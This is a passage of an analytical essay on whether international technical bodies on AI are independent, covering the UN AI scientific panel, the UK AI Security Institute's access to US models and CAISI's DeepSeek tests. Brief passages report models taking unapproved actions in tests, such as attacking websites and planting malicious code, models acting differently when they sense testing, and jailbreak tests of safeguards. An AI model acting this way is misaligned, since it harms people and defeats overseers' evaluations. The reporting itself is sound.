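The AI panel began as a recommendation from an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence without a vote, as the UN General Assembly's own record shows. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), contains these main rules:

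- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years in their personal capacity.
- No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation, and none may be employees of the UN system.
- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so after appointment.
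- The panel reports every year on existing research without prescribing policy, and leaves out military uses.
- Donors may support the panel with voluntary contributions, which must be public.

The resolution does not provide for governments to approve the text. It also does not specify how the panel should settle disagreements or who should review its drafts. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, attributes these gaps to political expediency, because governments could not agree on more detailed rules. He represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI and writes that they wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any such channel.

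The drafts fit his account. The June 2025 text (United Nations, 2025) limited how many members could share a nationality and asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to the candidates that states proposed. By 17 July, the draft had dropped both provisions and instead limited how many members could share an affiliation. The final resolution includes all three provisions.

Researchers had suggested giving states a larger role. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, would have paired a council of 40 member states with a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) recommended a broad UN report, produced over several years with states deeply involved, and a separate, faster report by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI. They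 warned that a purely scientist-led UN process, which is close to the design of the UN's panel, might dilute the discussion of risk and still lack the political legitimacy that comes from involving states.

Governments also keep some influence after appointing the members. The Assembly may decide at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The panel's first full report is due that year, so its members will be writing it while the governments they advise prepare to review the panel's future.

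### The vote and the 40 members

The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its AI panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Newsday reported that the American representative also said her country would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that she objected to "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

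The first objection is about the UN's mandate, which even a neutral panel could exceed, and has little to do with impartiality. But the panel does not regulate anyone, and the United States had let the resolution creating it pass without a vote six months earlier.

The complaint about transparency has more merit. The Secretary-General said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, which describes the process but not the reasons for choosing these 40. Britain, which voted for the panel, urged the panel's members to publish their procedures for writing reports and handling disagreement.

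The concern about authoritarian governments is harder to judge from a list of nationalities. Based on the countries given in its report, the panel has 13 members from Europe (counting Russia and Turkey), 12 from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa and seven from the Americas. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and Russia and Iran have one each. But the Iranian member, Hoda Heidari, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Members from Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis also work at American universities.

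Oweke adds that four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The two American members are a professor and a retired professor, so all four company employees must count towards other countries. At least ten of the 40 therefore work for, or retired from, American universities or companies. The limit of two per country makes the American presence look far smaller than it is, though working for an American employer does not make anyone an agent of the American government.

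Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and called this a potential conflict of interest. This objection is easier to check than Washington's because it concerns a particular person's job.

### The preliminary report

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report finds that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. It estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and concludes that most countries cannot assess the most capable models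 for themselves. It also lists questions that cannot yet be answered from the evidence, such as how AI will affect employment.

A few passages in the report could suggest authoritarian influence, but the likeliest explanation is that experts cite the work they know. The report credits Chinese developers with giving open AI models a "powerful impetus". It names GigaChat, a model from the Russian state-owned bank Sber, where Neznamov works, and lists Sber's annual AI conference among the places where developers and governments already meet. But the same passage on open models mentions work in France, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan and South Korea, all of which also have members on the panel. The report also warns that concentrated AI power could enable "authoritarian capture", a phrase one would not expect from a panel that Beijing or Moscow controlled.

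The text gives more support to the American complaint about the UN's ambitions. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* also says the panel proposed a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund to address unequal access. Because the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, it should be especially careful when it discusses a larger role for its parent organisation.

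### Whether the panel has shown its independence

A week after publication, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had asserted its independence without demonstrating it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, say explicitly that they have no evidence of capture. They want outsiders to be able to check for it, and they identify several obstacles:

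- The report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but gives no amounts or conditions.
- The panel has not published its members' declarations of interest.
- The report presents a "broad consensus" and does not show where the 40 experts disagreed, although its mandate includes documenting disagreement.
- It warns that developers assess their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them.
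- It emphasises the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks without explaining how the panel chose its priorities, which resemble the research interests of some prominent members.
- Its secretariat sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has policy aims of its own.

The first two complaints are the strongest, because the panel could answer them by publishing documents. Candidates had to disclose their interests to be nominated, so the UN presumably already holds the declarations. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database. The AI panel's secrecy is not unusual, since the IPCC also keeps its authors' disclosures confidential and has a committee review them, but IPCC authors rarely work for the companies whose products they assess.

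Oweke's account strengthens the complaint about the secretariat. He writes that governments were unwilling to give the job to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on expertise from across the UN. Staff from several agencies did help with the report, but that office coordinates the work and raises the money. One useful safeguard is that the people who help draft and edit the panel's texts answer to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University only for administration.

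The complaint about priorities is plausible but harder to prove. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. He has warned about catastrophic risk for years. But someone who believes the evidence for such risks is strong would both research them and emphasise them in a report, so the overlap between his concerns and the report's emphasis doesn't show whether the cause is bias or judgement. The panel could have made this easier to assess by publishing the topics it considered and its reasons for ranking them.

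Tucker and colleagues overstate their case in places. They write that neither the report nor the documents behind the panel address independence from governments or industry, but the resolution requires disclosure, and the report says each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. They also say it is unclear whether states filter the text, though the report states that the panel had "full discretion" over its content. They quote the report as saying that no member endorses every point, when it says only that no member is expected to. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

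The UN's description of the panel invites some of this criticism. Its press release called the members "independent of any government, company or institution" (United Nations, 2026). Several are company employees, so this is true only in the sense that they have promised not to take orders. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a more serious problem. It said that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. As with Grossi's candidacy, this does not show that anyone changed a finding, but the UN would have looked better if it had disclosed these ties before a journalist did.

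### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, an older assessment, has a different relationship with governments. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain led 28 countries and the European Union in launching what became the report, as Pouget and colleagues describe. The British government paid for it, chose Bengio as chair and placed the secretariat in what is now its AI Security Institute. Each country nominates one representative to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the chair and the expert writers have full discretion over the text.

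An interim report appeared in May 2024, with advisers from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The first full edition, in January 2025, again had advisers from 30 countries, including the United States and China. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also nominated an adviser. The second edition, in February 2026, had advisers from 29 countries. China was still among them, but the United States declined to back the report. According to Bengio, American officials had commented on earlier drafts.

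A government that backs the AI report commits itself to less than one that backs an IPCC report. Nominating an adviser does not mean agreeing to any of the report's wording, so a government can leave without contradicting itself. The American decision reduced the report's political support but did not change who wrote it or what the writers could say.

A single government, Britain's, funds and staffs the report, which gives suspicious readers an obvious reason to doubt its impartiality. China's continued participation suggests that this matters less than one might expect, at least for an assessment that does not accuse any country of wrongdoing. China may also have stayed because it could see drafts early while giving up very little.

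The two AI assessments have separate sponsors but are not fully independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The UN panel's preliminary report also cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for one of its main conclusions, that policymakers must act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late. Because the UN report partly repeats the other, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reports would be.

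### Credibility and uptake

The three designs give governments quite different amounts of control over the text, yet the United States rejected all three within about five weeks in early 2026:

| | IPCC | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | Elected bureau, mostly from government nominees | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints | Chair and secretariat |
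| What governments may do to the text | Approve or block each line of the summary | Nothing formal | Comment on drafts |
| Time between main reports | Six or seven years | One year | About one year |
| Who runs the secretariat | UN agencies | A UN office with its own policy role | British government |
| American position in early 2026 | Withdrew | Voted against | Declined to back it |

The United States left the IPCC even though it could block any sentence there. If its main concern had been a lack of control, it should have been happiest with that panel. One administration's decisions are limited evidence, since it was hostile to climate policy and to international regulation in general. But they suggest that control over a text does not win over a government that rejects the whole subject.

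Government control over a panel's text may do more to persuade governments that are undecided. A minister in a country with few climate scientists knows that delegates from similar countries questioned every line of the IPCC summary. The AI panel has a member from the minister's own country or a neighbouring one, but governments have no chance to object to what it writes. The developing countries that asked for a link to governments evidently thought this mattered. The drawback of requiring government approval is the kind of omission made in Berlin. On AI, omissions would most likely concern the United States and China, because they dominate the technology.

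The pace of AI progress is a strong argument against copying the IPCC's full timetable. The preliminary report cites research finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double ten times in a six-year cycle, a thousandfold increase. But drafting and review take up most of those six years, and delegates need only a week or two to approve a summary. Governments could therefore approve a short summary every year, though they would have to repeat the same political fights each time.

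It is too early to say how much governments will use the AI panel's work. More than 30 of its members were due to attend a meeting of governments in Geneva within a week of publication. In September Bengio, the panel's co-chair, spoke at the UN Security Council alongside the heads of AI companies. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* notes that he was the only speaker from outside the industry, apart from the countries' representatives. The invitation shows that governments are willing to listen to Bengio, who was already famous, but not that they have accepted the panel's findings.

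The AI panel could adopt the more useful half of the IPCC's procedure without giving governments a veto. The IPCC publishes the comments that governments and experts make on its drafts, together with the authors' replies. If the AI panel did the same for its 2027 report, a government could put its objection on record and readers could see whether the panel had changed a sentence in response. Publishing the comments and replies would not commit any government to the result, but it would make pressure from governments visible and meet much of the Umeå researchers' demand for evidence of how the panel reaches its conclusions.

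## The UK AI Security Institute and its access to American models

The AI Security Institute, which houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, mainly tests AI models for the British government. Its results are influential abroad because few other governments can run such tests. But it gets access to the most capable models before release only when American companies agree to share them, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of those companies to hold back new models. At the time, British ministers were offering their country as an "honest broker" on AI.

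### What the institute does and who pays for it

Ministers created the institute in November 2023 without legislation, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. It is part of a government department, so ministers can instruct it. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and narrowed its work to national security threats, leaving out subjects such as bias and discrimination.

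The staff give a model difficult tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and see how far it gets. They also try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. They have found that leading models can complete cybersecurity tasks that would normally need a professional with more than ten years' experience. A success like this is more informative than a failure, because when a model fails, the testers may not have found the right way to ask, and some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently.

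British taxpayers fund the institute, which has a budget of about £66 million a year, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. That is roughly eight times what the American government spends on its own testing body, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The institute also gives away Inspect, its testing software, so foreign researchers can repeat some of its work on models that are already public, but they have to rely on the institute's own account of its tests on models that are not yet public.

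There is some evidence that the institute's public statements can be trusted. In August 2026 it announced that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions during its tests, including attacking websites and trying to plant malicious code. Both companies share their models voluntarily, so the institute risked losing access by publishing this. However, Anthropic had already admitted to similar incidents, which made the announcement less embarrassing.

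### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only. It presented the model as its most advanced for biology and cybersecurity. The Financial Times reported eight days later that the British institute had not received it. This was the first time the institute had missed testing an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

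Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times story, says nobody had confirmed such a request. The suspicion was natural because in June the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using earlier Anthropic models.

Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the Anthropic model. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. De Zoete added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

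On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The report relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

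The senior American official gave two reasons: the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The first is sensible because a model that can find unknown flaws in software endangers everyone who has not yet fixed them. But British systems face the same danger, so Britain has an equally good reason to want the models early.

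The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, described it as a change. The official's account is consistent with the British test of Astra only if American agencies had tested Astra first.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Gemini example proves little, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not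 Google. Narayan did not list the other models, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | The institute's director, in writing |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models | Unnamed American and British officials, and another unnamed source |
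| Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Nobody on the record; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph; Narayan confirmed the access but not the terms |
| The institute is testing the latest models | Narayan, who named only Gemini 4 Argon |

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* describes the White House's request as a "ban" that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That may be true, but Anthropic released the model more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and no source has said publicly when the White House made it.

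When a reporter asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit reported that he was nevertheless "very confident" that the tests would go ahead. His caution was justified, because British law does not oblige the companies to share anything, and a government that dropped its request after a few weeks could make it again just as quickly.

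This suggests that Washington could decide which models the British institute examines, but not that it changed a British finding. If the institute publishes nothing about a new model, its staff may have found no serious problem, or they may never have received the model. Rost notes that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access. The institute could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing, for every major release, whether it had access to the model, for how long and with what restrictions.

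### The American counterpart

The UK institute's American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the standards agency NIST. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024), the agreements were not legally binding. The US institute planned to work with the UK institute on feedback to the companies.

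Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The center still tests American models and makes voluntary agreements with developers, but its tasks now include looking for hidden weaknesses in the products of "adversary" countries, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with Trump's order that agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", though most of its published work appeared under the name CAISI.

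The center has also moved closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reports that around April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it. One was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If both reports are right, the official whose office asked companies to keep models from the British also helped run the American body that tests such models. This is not improper for a national agency, but it gives other countries little reason to treat CAISI as a neutral judge.

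### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

CAISI's best-known publications concern DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. The White House had told the center in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. That September, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

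On 1 May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evaluation used nine sets of test questions on cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI estimated a single level of ability for each model using a statistical method from school examinations that accounts for how hard each question is, rather than averaging the scores. The American model closest to DeepSeek's level was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. It also concluded that the gap was growing.

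The results differ a great deal between subjects. These figures come from a summary on the Russian site Takoekino.pro:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (unpublished questions) | about 32% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| Repairing real software | 74% | 81% (GPT-5.5) |
| Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Critics noticed that two of the nine question sets were private and that DeepSeek did worst on those two. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the overall result. But there is a good technical reason for keeping questions private, since a model may have memorised the answers to public ones during training. The large gaps could mean that DeepSeek's public scores are inflated, or that CAISI chose private tests on which American models do well. Testers from a third country could help settle this by choosing their own unpublished questions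 in the same subjects.

The critics also objected to CAISI's price comparison, which excluded American models that performed much worse than DeepSeek or cost much more, leaving only GPT-5.4 mini. If CAISI meant to favor the American side, the exclusions didn't achieve it, because DeepSeek was still cheaper in five of the seven tests.

### Other estimates of the gap

The British institute has studied the same question and reached a conclusion less favourable to the Americans. In July 2026 it estimated that the best freely downloadable Chinese models, including V4 Pro, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly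 steady gap.

The three sources disagree mainly about the trend. CAISI's estimate of eight months is only slightly outside the British range, but one body thinks the gap is widening, another that it is shrinking, and a third that it has barely changed. A trend is easier to distort than a single estimate because it depends on which older models and tests the researchers include.

A narrowing gap between the United States and China is useful to some people in Washington. David Sacks, a White House adviser, used China's rapid progress to argue against heavy regulation in the United States. The apparent conflict between the British estimate and an ally's interests is therefore a weak reason to trust the estimate more.

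The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference in performance at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. This can be consistent with a gap of eight months, because when the leading models all score above 90% on a test, a few points may represent many months of work.

A Chinese editor's introduction to another American report gives a better idea of how such assessments can look from China. The report, by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The editor, whose translation appeared on the business site Huxiu, told readers that the report did not represent objective facts and that talk of threats served to lobby for suppressing China. Like Iran in its complaints about the nuclear inspectors,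 the editor criticized the motive rather than the measurements.

### What to infer when a state tests a rival's product

A tester can mislead people by choosing which accurate scores to publish. Suppose two models are equally good, and each beats the other on ten of 20 tests. A government could run all 20, publish nine of the ten that its own country's model won, and report that its model won every published test. CAISI did nothing this extreme, since it published tests on which DeepSeek nearly matched the best American models. But a milder selection would be hard to detect from the published results.

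Readers can still learn much from CAISI. The most believable findings are those that favour DeepSeek, such as its low price, its strength in mathematics and CAISI's judgement that it was the most capable Chinese model so far. The next most believable are those that anyone can check. DeepSeek's models are public, so a laboratory in Brazil or India can download one and repeat the test of its safeguards. The claims that depend on private questions, or on how CAISI combined the subjects, deserve the most caution.

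Because Chinese models are open, American and British testers can examine them without asking Beijing, but Chinese testers have no comparable access to Mythos 5.1. CAISI can therefore publish a detailed list of a Chinese model's faults, and China cannot respond with an equally detailed study of the strongest American model.

### The international network

Joint testing by several countries would reduce these problems. In May 2024 governments meeting in Seoul agreed to connect their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its first members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

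The members' first joint exercise used Llama 3.1, a model that the American company Meta had made public. Several institutes ran the same tests on it to see whether their results would match, and found that small differences in method affected the results. Later exercises covered AI agents, which act on a computer with little supervision, and safeguards in ten languages. This work is useful for a future inspectorate, because two countries can hardly have a productive discussion about a model's danger if their laboratories get different scores from the same test. But the first exercise used a model that was already public, so it provides little evidence of whether members would share an unreleased one.

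In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. It dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done. The United States remained a member, but Rost writes that it has withdrawn from commitments to joint testing and that the network "has frayed". That withdrawal harms the network more than another member's absence would, because the United States has most of the leading developers.

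### Britain as an "honest broker"

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and help draw up a single set of global principles for frontier AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme" the same week. Politico published its report about the institute within days.

Britain has some qualifications for the role. Its AI industry is smaller than America's, so it has less to protect, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Its institute has published unwelcome findings about the companies it depends on, and China has kept an adviser on the International AI Safety Report even though Britain runs the secretariat.

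But Britain is also a close American ally. In February 2025 both countries declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which China signed. And Chinese officials could see in September that a request from the White House might be enough to keep a model from British testers. Britain can't promise Beijing that it will examine every powerful American model, because the companies and, in practice, the US government decide which models it can test.

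A mediator close to one side can be more useful than a neutral one if it can persuade that side to make concessions. The Telegraph reported that Narayan lobbied for the American reversal, and he seems to have succeeded within three weeks. This is modest evidence that Britain has influence in Washington, though persuading the White House to let an ally test models is much easier than persuading it to accept common rules with China.

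Burnham has since relied on the institute more openly. On 30 November he asked it to publish a letter from its directors and quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee, where he called for an international agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20. The directors wrote that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that they were "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted both the warning and the uncertainty, so he did not misrepresent them.

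He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The institute will therefore propose standards while its own government campaigns for an agreement on the same subject. Even if its scientists write what they believe, a sceptical government can point out that a politician chose when they published it. The institute would be less open to this objection if it published its assessments on a fixed timetable.

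## What the cases share, and whether being seen as neutral brings authority

Some accusations of bias have done almost no harm to the technical body accused, while others have led to it losing a member, a large part of its budget or access to the sites it was supposed to inspect.

| Body and episode | Channel of influence | Who objected | What the body did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF and World Bank lending | Votes, top posts, and staff who know what the largest shareholder wants | About a third of surveyed officials | Kept weighted votes | Very little; governments in trouble still borrow |
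| World Bank, *Doing Business* | China's support for a capital increase; Saudi contracts for advice | The Bank's own staff | Hired outside investigators | The ranking ended in 2021 |
| IAEA and Iran | Board votes and requests for reports | Iran, Russia, China | Defended its findings, then proposed a gradual return | Iran shut out inspectors; the Agency lost track of enriched uranium |
| OPCW, removal of Bustani | American threat to stop paying | Bustani, Russia | Dismissed him and lost in court | A new head, and compensation for the old one |
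| OPCW and Syria | A majority vote to let staff name attackers | Russia, Syria, Iran | Investigated the leaks, then published a fuller report | Consensus broke down, even on the budget |
| WHO and COVID-19 | China's control of data and access | United States, Taiwan | Asked for laboratory audits; appointed new experts | The United States left, taking about 18% of the funding |
| ISO, the IEC and NIST, Dual EC | The NSA's experts and drafts | A few cryptographers, and many more after 2013 | Withdrew the generator | Experts rejected two later NSA ciphers |
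| ICANN | Contract with the US government | Brazil, other governments, technical organisations | Took on shared oversight when the contract expired | Later decisions no longer looked American |
| ITU, New IP | Proposal from Chinese companies and a ministry | Western governments, engineers | Did not adopt it | Very little |
| IPCC summaries | Line-by-line approval by governments | Some of the authors | Kept the deleted figures in the chapters | The procedure survived |
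| UN AI panel | Appointments, donors and the secretariat | United States, Ukraine, outside researchers | The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest | The panel continued without American support |
| UK AI Security Institute | American control of access to models | Some British officials | A minister lobbied Washington | Access returned on unpublished terms |

### What the accusations cost

The damage to each body depended more on what the objector could withhold than on how good the evidence was. Investigators documented the tampering at the World Bank almost hour by hour, and the case against the NSA is nearly as strong, yet neither affair led a member to leave the organisation involved. There is much less evidence that a government changed an IAEA finding. But Iran controls its own nuclear sites, so its distrust left the Agency unable to locate the enriched uranium. Ukraine's objection to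 a member of the UN's AI panel was more specific than the American complaint about authoritarian influence, but Ukraine had little that the panel needed. Lost cooperation is therefore a poor measure of how biased a body is, or even of how biased most governments think it is.

Hidden influence does a technical body no harm until somebody discovers it. Dual EC did ISO almost no harm outside a small circle of cryptographers for about eight years. Then distrust spread to ciphers that nobody had broken, because once a secret intervention comes to light, people can't tell how many others there are. Open influence did less of this kind of harm. When delegates deleted the emissions figures in Berlin, readers could still find them in the chapters.

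Open influence can still do lasting damage. Every head of the OPCW since 2002 has known that a threat to the budget and 48 votes can end a term early. The table can't show that hidden influence is usually worse for a body's reputation, because it leaves out the interventions that nobody discovered. If most of those stay secret, a government may reasonably expect to intervene without being caught.

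### Objections to procedure and objections to results

Governments usually say they object to the procedure. A fair test of this claim is how they react when the same organisation produces a result they like. Israel accused the IAEA of capitulating to Iran when it closed two inquiries in 2023, but later welcomed a Board resolution against Iran. The United States complained that the WHO was not independent of its members, and also that no American had ever led it. Russia praised the OPCW's independence in 2002 and later attacked its investigators when they reported on Syria.

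The more convincing objections came from people with no obvious reason to dislike the result. World Bank employees reported that their employer's ranking had been tampered with, and German and Israeli delegates opposed ciphers from a friendly government. But such people can still be wrong. The two inspectors who dissented over Douma also had no obvious stake in the dispute, and the 2023 investigation found against them.

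A self-interested complaint can also be correct. Bustani wanted to clear his name, and the judges agreed that he had not had a fair hearing. Russia wanted to discredit the Douma report, but OPCW managers do seem to have handled the dissenting inspectors badly. An organisation that responds only to the motive behind a complaint leaves the fault uncorrected, and other critics can then raise it.

### Which repairs worked

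The remedies that worked either removed the channel of influence or gave outsiders something to check. After its contract with the US government expired, ICANN could refuse to disconnect Russia without the refusal looking like Washington's decision. Cryptographers began to demand that the NSA explain the design of its ciphers, and rejected the ciphers when the explanations were inadequate. The World Bank stopped the tampering with *Doing Business* by discontinuing the report, but this deprived many governments and investors of a ranking they used.

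Assurances and internal inquiries achieved much less. The OPCW's inquiry into the Douma leaks, for example, left the doubts about the cylinders unanswered.

No reform in the table brought back a government that had withdrawn or denied access. The WHO reopened the question of a laboratory accident and raised China's dues, but the United States still left. The British institute regained its access without changing anything, because a minister persuaded the White House. Reforms may do more to reassure undecided governments. These governments rarely explain their positions publicly, so surveys of their officials are better evidence than the disputes are.

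### Officials defer to bodies that they think are biased

Most scholars have assumed that a secretariat loses authority if people think it takes sides. Liese and colleagues tested this by writing to the heads of policy units in national ministries in 121 countries. They asked about nine secretariats and eight fields, four in agriculture and four in finance. They received 362 questionnaires, a response rate of 38%, which gave them 1,785 judgements. Almost half of the respondents had worked on their subject for more than ten years.

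The survey used a strict measure of expert authority. Officials rated, on a seven-point scale, how far their unit had considered a secretariat's advice because they regarded the secretariat as an expert whose advice needed no further examination. They also answered questions about how impartial and objective (free of ideological bias) the secretariat was, and about its impact, meaning how much it contributed to solving current problems at the global level.

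Perceived impact had the strongest association with authority. Its standardised coefficient was 0.534 in the basic model and 0.360 after the researchers controlled for pressure from third parties, the organisation's power to coerce, and how well the advice fitted national policy. The second figure means that officials who rated a secretariat's impact one standard deviation higher rated its authority about a third of a standard deviation higher. The coefficients for objectivity were much smaller, at 0.115 and 0.144, and those for impartiality were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

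Impartiality still had no significant effect when Liese and colleagues removed impact from the model, so it does not appear to work indirectly by making a secretariat more effective. They also found no sign that officials care about impartiality only when the advice contradicts their own government's policy.

As in the survey on the two lenders, each official answered all the questions at once, which seriously weakens the finding on impact. But the resulting bias should also have led officials who liked a secretariat to call it impartial, producing a link between impartiality and authority. The absence of that link is therefore more believable than the exact strength of the link between impact and authority.

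Objectivity mattered only in some circumstances. It was associated with more authority when officials thought the organisation had little power to coerce, or when others put little pressure on them to follow its advice. The article contradicts itself on whether objectivity also mattered when the advice suited national policy. For organisations with more power to coerce, perceived impact was the only significant factor.

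Being seen as impartial does not always bring authority. In the related survey on the IMF and the World Bank, officials trusted the secretariats' impartiality most in monetary policy. Yet Liese and colleagues found that the two lenders had less expert authority in that field than in others. Central banks employ many economists of their own, so they probably have less need to accept outside advice without checking it.

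If authority depends mainly on apparent competence, a badly qualified appointee may do more harm than a partisan one. Arias and Carnegie examined more than 1,600 senior appointments in the United Nations system between 1950 and 2022 and found that populist governments were more likely than others to appoint under-qualified people, but only in powerful states. Governments could therefore weaken a technical body by appointing under-qualified people, without trying to change its findings.

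### Authority without much legitimacy

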